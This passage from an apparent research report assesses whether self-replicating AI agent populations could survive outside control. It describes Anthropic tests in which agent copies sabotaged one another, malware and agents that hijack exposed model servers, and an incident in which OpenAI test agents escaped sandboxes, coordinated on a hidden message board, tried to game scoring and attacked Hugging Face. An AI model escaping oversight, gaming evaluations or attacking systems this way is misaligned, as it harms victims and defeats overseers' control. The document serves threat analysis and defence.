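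Extra copies on a machine that an agent already holds don't raise the reproduction number, because it counts only new hosts. The copies share the machine's memory and processing power, and the resulting slowdown can expose them. The Morris worm of 1988, a fixed program rather than an AI, had the same problem. It infected the same computers repeatedly until many became too slow to use, which drew attention to it almost at once. A few spare copies on different machines can protect a population against losses, but a population on scarce hardware can't run many.

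### Copies that make the same mistake

Copies of one model tend to behave alike. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* described several experiments with groups of its Claude models. In one, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 independently gave their first version of the code the same name. In another, agents managing jobs for a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

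A wild population could fail in the same way. If one copy decides that a certain kind of device is worth attacking, most of the others may decide the same and compete for the same hosts. If one copy misreads a warning and shuts itself down, most of the others may too. As in the earlier model, such shared failures can shrink a population whose average reproduction number is above 1. Anthropic expects copies in the wild to behave less alike than those in its tests, because each would have different notes and surroundings, but still more alike than people would.

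Working together doesn't reliably correct such errors. In Anthropic's game-building test, groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of contributions that made it into the finished program fell as the groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by keeping to their own files and hardly working together. Sonnet 5 was the only model that both shared work and finished most of it.

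Anthropic also had 45 agents search for flaws in software as a group and compared them with agents working separately. The group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, but the group used about four times as much computing and searched more of the code. In the parts that both searched, the two approaches found about as many flaws for the same amount of computing. These results give only weak support to Crawley and Tanaka's assumption that agents become more successful as their number grows. That seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

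### Copies that fight one another

In one test, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model incompatible instructions. Each had to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, but in a different programming language. Each copy started with no information about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested.

Every model soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents locked one another out of the machine, stopped one another's programs, and left behind malicious code that kept doing so automatically. Some passed their work off as another agent's. The agents had not been instructed to attack anyone. Each had a task it couldn't finish while the others kept undoing its work.

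How the conflict ended depended on the model. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended when one agent shut out the rest, or did not end within the four hours. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce. Some of those agents held a contest to decide which language to use, and the losers gave up their original instructions. Anthropic cautions that more capable models weren't simply more peaceful, since the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace.

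Copies in a wild population would start with the same instructions, so they would have less reason to fight. But their instructions could drift apart, and two copies might compete for the same machine even if they agreed on everything else. Botnets already have this problem, as the rivalry between versions of Mirai showed.

Fighting between copies adds to the removal rate. In the worked example, the population stops growing when it loses 11 percent of its copies a day, and defenders already remove 5 percent. If fighting destroyed another 6 percent, growth would stop without any extra effort from defenders. But copies would probably meet less often in a smaller population, so fighting would be more likely to limit the population's size than to wipe it out.

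Anthropic tested only its own models, and the truces came mostly from the newest of them. A weight-based replicator would probably use a small, openly available model, and these experiments don't show whether copies of such a model would make peace, keep fighting or fail to notice one another.

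## AI agents and AI-driven malware observed outside the laboratory

In experiments by Anthropic, Palisade, and Guan and colleagues, agents copied themselves on machines that researchers had prepared. On real networks, AI models have so far appeared in attacks that people launched, in an accident during tests at OpenAI, and in agents that hobbyists run at home. None of these cases has all the elements a wild population needs, but several show how one of those elements fares against real defenders.

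### Malware that consults a model

The simplest design adds a model to an ordinary malicious program. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware that attackers were using in real operations and that changed its behaviour as it ran. One such program, PromptFlux, installs other malware. ThaiCERT's *Google Warns* (2025) explains that PromptFlux contacts Gemini, Google's hosted model, for help disguising its code. According to ThreatCluster, PromptFlux was experimental, but attackers had deployed a second program, PromptSteal, which steals data, in Ukraine.

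To keep running as intended, malware like PromptFlux needs access to both someone's computer and a model provider. Google can cancel any Gemini account that it links to PromptFlux. The security company Field Effect advises organisations to monitor traffic to AI services and restrict access tokens, which could cut the malware off from its model even if the provider never noticed it.

Malware that used a model only to rewrite itself could keep running if it lost access to the model, but its code would stop changing and it would last only until antivirus software recognised it. Malware that got its commands from the model would stop working immediately, because it would have no instructions to carry out.

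It's unclear whether adaptability has made these programs last longer. Changing its disguise may delay a program's removal, but each request for a new disguise creates network traffic that a fixed program would not. Decipher's *Google* (2025) called the programs' capabilities "still nascent".

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers using AI to speed up reconnaissance, deception and malware development. If attackers use a model only to help write malware, copies already in circulation don't need the model, so it can't be a weak point for them later.

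The security company Darktrace investigated a case in which somebody used a model to write a cryptocurrency miner and infected at least 91 machines with it, as Mexico Business News' *LLMs Make Advanced Cyberattacks Accessible to Anyone* reports. The miner had no code for spreading itself, and it had apparently earned about $6.50, or seven cents per machine. The miner had no inference to pay for, but an agent continuously using the dollar-an-hour model that Qu and colleagues cite would have spent that income in six and a half hours.

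### An agent that ran a whole attack

In another case, the security company Sysdig concluded that an agent had carried out an extortion attack from start to finish. Express Computer's *Meet JADEPUFFER* describes how the agent broke into an exposed server, collected passwords and keys, and moved on to a second server. It encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records there, deleted the originals and left a demand for Bitcoin.

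Adaptability helped the agent get in. It created an administrator account on the second server, failed to log in with it, tested two possible explanations at once and corrected its code. This took 31 seconds. A fixed script would have stopped at the failed login unless its author had anticipated the fault.

There is much less evidence about survival. Sysdig saw similar behaviour in sessions weeks apart, so somebody or something must have kept restarting the agent or supplying it with a model. A ransom demand brings in no money unless a victim pays, and whoever receives the Bitcoin may not want to spend it on the agent.

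### Agents that run on other people's models

An attacker who steals access to AI models can avoid paying for inference and relying on one provider. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that Symantec, a security company, described an agent that does this on 21 October 2026. The agent looks for AI services left open to the internet or uses stolen keys to paid accounts. The hijacked model plans the attack, the agent's own software carries it out against other victims, and the model's owner pays for the computing.

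Symantec found the agent with a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service to attract attackers. In the summer of 2026 the agent's operators mistook the decoy for a real model and sent it their complete instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). They told the model to find targets, break in, steal data and install cryptocurrency miners, and allowed it up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) adds that the agent was supposed to reinfect the same machines repeatedly. Mirai also reinfected devices after reboots removed it.

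Symantec did not see the agent do any of this, because its honeypot never ran the attackers' tools. Arab48's *قراصنة يستهدفون نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي لتحويلها إلى أدوات للهجمات الإلكترونية* (2026) points out that the 100,000 steps are a design limit, not recorded activity. According to iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, the researchers had no evidence that anyone had used the agent in large-scale attacks.

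The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most requests came from attackers looking for open services or trying stolen keys, and a single attacker can use many addresses. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec doesn't say how many attackers were involved or how many victims the agent had. How long the agent ran and whether anything has stopped it are also unknown.

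People built and launched this agent, so it isn't a wild population. But Symantec, quoted by TechRadar, said the agent's tools for finding more keys and open services "point to a design meant to sustain itself". An API-based replicator with these tools could survive losing any one supplier by moving to another.

Many servers are potentially available to agents. Infobae reports that two security firms, SentinelLabs and Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable servers running one popular program for hosting models. About half could carry out automated actions as well as produce text. If each agent used one server at a time, and the server's owner permanently closed it after a day, the 175,000 servers would last 100 agents almost five years but 1,000 agents less than six months, assuming no new servers appeared.

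These exposed servers resemble the neglected routers that Mozi runs on, except that they already have a model installed. The agent has to use whatever model the owner chose, which may be too weak to plan an attack or may refuse to. The operators of Symantec's agent included instructions for overcoming a commercial model's refusals, but the honeypot could not show whether these worked.

Other attackers target the same servers. Between March and May 2026, honeypots run by Zenity Labs caught three operators using hijacked models to power hacking tools or agents. Infobae reported that one of them had aimed an automated attack at a French auction site. On 12 June, Sysdig observed another attacker using an exposed model to direct a hacking tool. As more attackers use a server, it slows down and its owner is more likely to investigate, so the servers that are easiest to hijack may also be the first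 to become unavailable.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on computing power supplied by OpenAI, which was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string of text, called a flag. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those 198 were impossible.

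The agents worked in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) without direct internet access. But they could all fetch software from the same internal server, and some discovered they could use it to leave messages for one another. They then exploited flaws in that server to reach the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents worked together. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. An unreleased research model powered about 95 percent of the agents involved,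 and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours of opening the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they expected an automated judge to read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring.

OpenAI had not set up such a judge, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Hundreds of them had spent days on a problem that didn't exist. The agents shared useful discoveries on their message board, but they also spread this mistake there, and their cooperation did not correct it.

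### What the agents could do together

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. The agents achieved some of this by dividing up the work. One agent found working Hugging Face passwords or keys and posted them, a second reproduced an attack that the first had discovered, and a third gained the ability to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. Others then specialised in different parts of the network.

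The agents also passed work to successors. The agent that had started the main board was running low on its computing budget when another agent with the same task and a much larger budget appeared. The first agent sent the newcomer its notes, and the newcomer later issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a wild population, a copy that was about to stop could pass on what it had learned in the same way.

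Some agents ruined their own chances of success in order to get information for the others. Agents with little budget left, for instance, tried to take down the software they were supposed to break into, to see whether an easier version would replace it. Several crashed or ended their own runs in such experiments. These are fatal errors in the model of population growth, but they could still help the population if the survivors learned enough from them.

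The agents also sometimes failed to coordinate, duplicating work and getting into conflicts. By 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scoring. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and they worry that this made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

### Four interruptions

Several things stopped the agents, or some of them, during July. OpenAI's and Wijk and colleagues' accounts together show what survived each time.

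| Date | What stopped the agents | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | OpenAI took the software server offline and replaced it, which erased an earlier message board | Agents were using a new board within about 20 hours of the first new runs |
| 12 July | Many agents stopped at the same moment, for unknown reasons | The attack slowed, and the leading coordinators did not return |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents | Agents kept working inside OpenAI's network |
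| 20–25 July | OpenAI ended the test, then shut down the research model | OpenAI found and shut down one more version of the model on 29 July |

The quick recovery after 6 July is the best sign of resilience in the incident. The agent that started the main board did not know of any other board, so it was not simply continuing earlier agents' work. OpenAI's explanation is that the research model was trained while the earlier board existed, that this training rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, and that the habit remained in the model's weights after the board was erased.

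A wild population would be unlikely to recover in the same way, because it would need the hardware and skill to retrain its own model. But it could start out with a model that already had such habits.

The interruption on 12 July suggests the opposite. The agents that stopped included all eleven that the investigators' analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down. The remaining agents lost momentum, but they had also found little of use at Hugging Face by then, so losing the coordinators may not have been the only cause.

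Some of the agents still running reacted poorly when Hugging Face cut them off the next day. One guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another posted on the message board that an access token no longer worked. These are only a few examples, but they show that an agent that can break into a company may still not realise that defenders have found it.

On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found code and key material that earlier agents had left on the software server, and used them to regain administrator access. Discoveries could therefore outlast the agents that made them, and cleaning a host does not secure it if later agents can still read the notes and keys.

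### How defenders found the agents

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted through the company's security alerts, and connections between these alerts revealed the break-in. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the attackers' first recorded action was on 9 July and their last was on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access.

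The agents made little effort to hide. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of their actions, and Hugging Face removed the agents within days. This fits the sceptics' expectation that agents are easy to notice, at least for a company with a security team.

OpenAI took longer, although the agents were running on its own systems. An agent left the first known note on 12 May, and an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff who investigated found the message board but advised that the test could continue. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, ten weeks after the first note.

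People had therefore seen the agents several times before anyone understood what they were doing, but for most of those ten weeks the sightings did little to raise the removal rate.

### What the incident cannot show about survival

The agents had stolen credentials and moved files, but their models still ran on servers that OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could stop them once it understood the problem. If someone had copied the model weights to servers outside OpenAI's control, agents running there could have continued.

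The population also grew because OpenAI supplied new agents, which could not happen in the wild. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, including new batches on 10 and 11 July, and some of these found the message board and joined in. Because the board gained members by recruitment rather than reproduction, its growth cannot be used to estimate a reproduction number.

The closest thing to copying was a script that the agents installed on Hugging Face's servers, which regularly fetched commands and sent back results. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of these servers. The script was ordinary fixed code, and the model ran elsewhere. Michael Bailey describes this hybrid design, and the incident shows that agents can adopt it without being told to.

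The agents' computing was also expensive. OpenAI hasn't published the agents' budgets, but Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of model credits to analyse what the agents had done, and that figure covers the analysis alone. An agent that earned $200 a week, like the blogging agent that Qu and colleagues cite, would need more than 38 years to earn that much, though 700 such agents could earn it in about three weeks if they all found customers and had no other costs.

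The same agents might have been able to pay for their own computing or run on stolen hardware. They found credentials, exploited unknown flaws and used other people's servers as staging posts, all of which would help. But they used these abilities to get a better score on a test, where computing was free and they did not need to replace themselves.

### Agents that hobbyists leave running

OpenClaw is free software that lets people run an AI agent on their own computer and send it instructions through messaging apps. The agent can act at regular intervals without new instructions, so it may keep working after its owner stops paying attention. It stores its character, aims and memories in text files, much like the agents in the argument about personality self-replicators.

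Nobody appears to have followed a sample of OpenClaw agents over time, so the number that stay active is unknown. Counts of downloads and registered accounts would include agents that people tried once and then switched off. Agents probably stop running mostly for ordinary reasons, such as the owner turning off the computer, a payment failing, or an update breaking something that nobody repairs.

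The cost of the model probably matters most. A forgotten agent that runs every half hour and uses 20,000 tokens each time would cost about $86 a month at $3 per million tokens, which many owners would notice on a bill. At 40 cents per million, it would cost about $12 a month, and some people leave subscriptions of that size running for years. A cheap agent could survive on a neglected bank account, as Mozi survives on neglected routers.

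A forgotten agent would leave no descendants. If 5 percent of forgotten agents stopped each month and nobody started new ones, a population of 1,000 would shrink to about 540 after a year and 46 after five years. Their instructions might outlast them, since the *AgentWorm* experiment passed instructions between agents that already had models.

### No documented self-sustaining population

Nobody has publicly documented a population of AI agents that obtains its own computing power, replaces the agents it loses and has no person in charge. This lends the sceptics some support, but researchers could also have missed a population that was too small or too ordinary-looking to recognise.

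The methods that revealed past botnets work less well for slow agents. Researchers studying Mirai monitored 4.7 million addresses, or about one in 900 of all possible addresses. If 300 copies of the fixed worm from the earlier worked example each tried 1,000 random addresses a day, they would reach the monitored ones about 330 times a day. Three hundred copies of the agent, each trying one random address every two days, would reach them about once every six days. Because the agent actually chooses promising targets, it might never reach them, although it would be easier to spot if it scanned widely to find those targets.

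To find AI attackers, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* presents a fake vulnerable service with features that help distinguish language models from other visitors. It has recorded more than 16.6 million interactions. When the total was 12.4 million, the security company Dropzone AI reported that only a small subset had shown signs of AI. This suggests that AI attackers were rare at the time, at least among those targeting weakly protected servers. It doesn't rule out agents that seek other targets or that the honeypot fails to detect.

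Investigators can identify an AI agent without learning whether anyone supervises it. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system was responsible but not which model powered it. OpenAI later recognised its own agents from its internal records. If the agents had belonged to a wild population, no company would have had records to check, and investigators might have assumed that an unknown criminal was running them.

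Larger populations would be much harder to miss. If 5 percent of copies were removed each day, a stable population of 100 would lose about 1,800 copies a year, and one of 1,000 would lose about 18,000. Suppose the people who clean up infected machines have a one in 1,000 chance of recognising each lost copy as part of a wild population. The smaller population would then have about a 16 percent chance of going unrecognised for a year, and the larger one would have less than a one in 80 million chance.

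These figures assume that each discovery is an independent chance to recognise the population. If everyone mistakes the copies for ordinary malware with a human operator, a thousand discoveries are no more likely to expose the population than one. This mistake seems unlikely when the copies carry their own model, because the model files are large and easy to identify. It is more plausible for hybrids, whose hosts mostly carry a small fixed program, and for agents that use models on exposed servers. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against thousands of replicators that carry their own models, but weak evidence against a few dozen agents that are harder to recognise.
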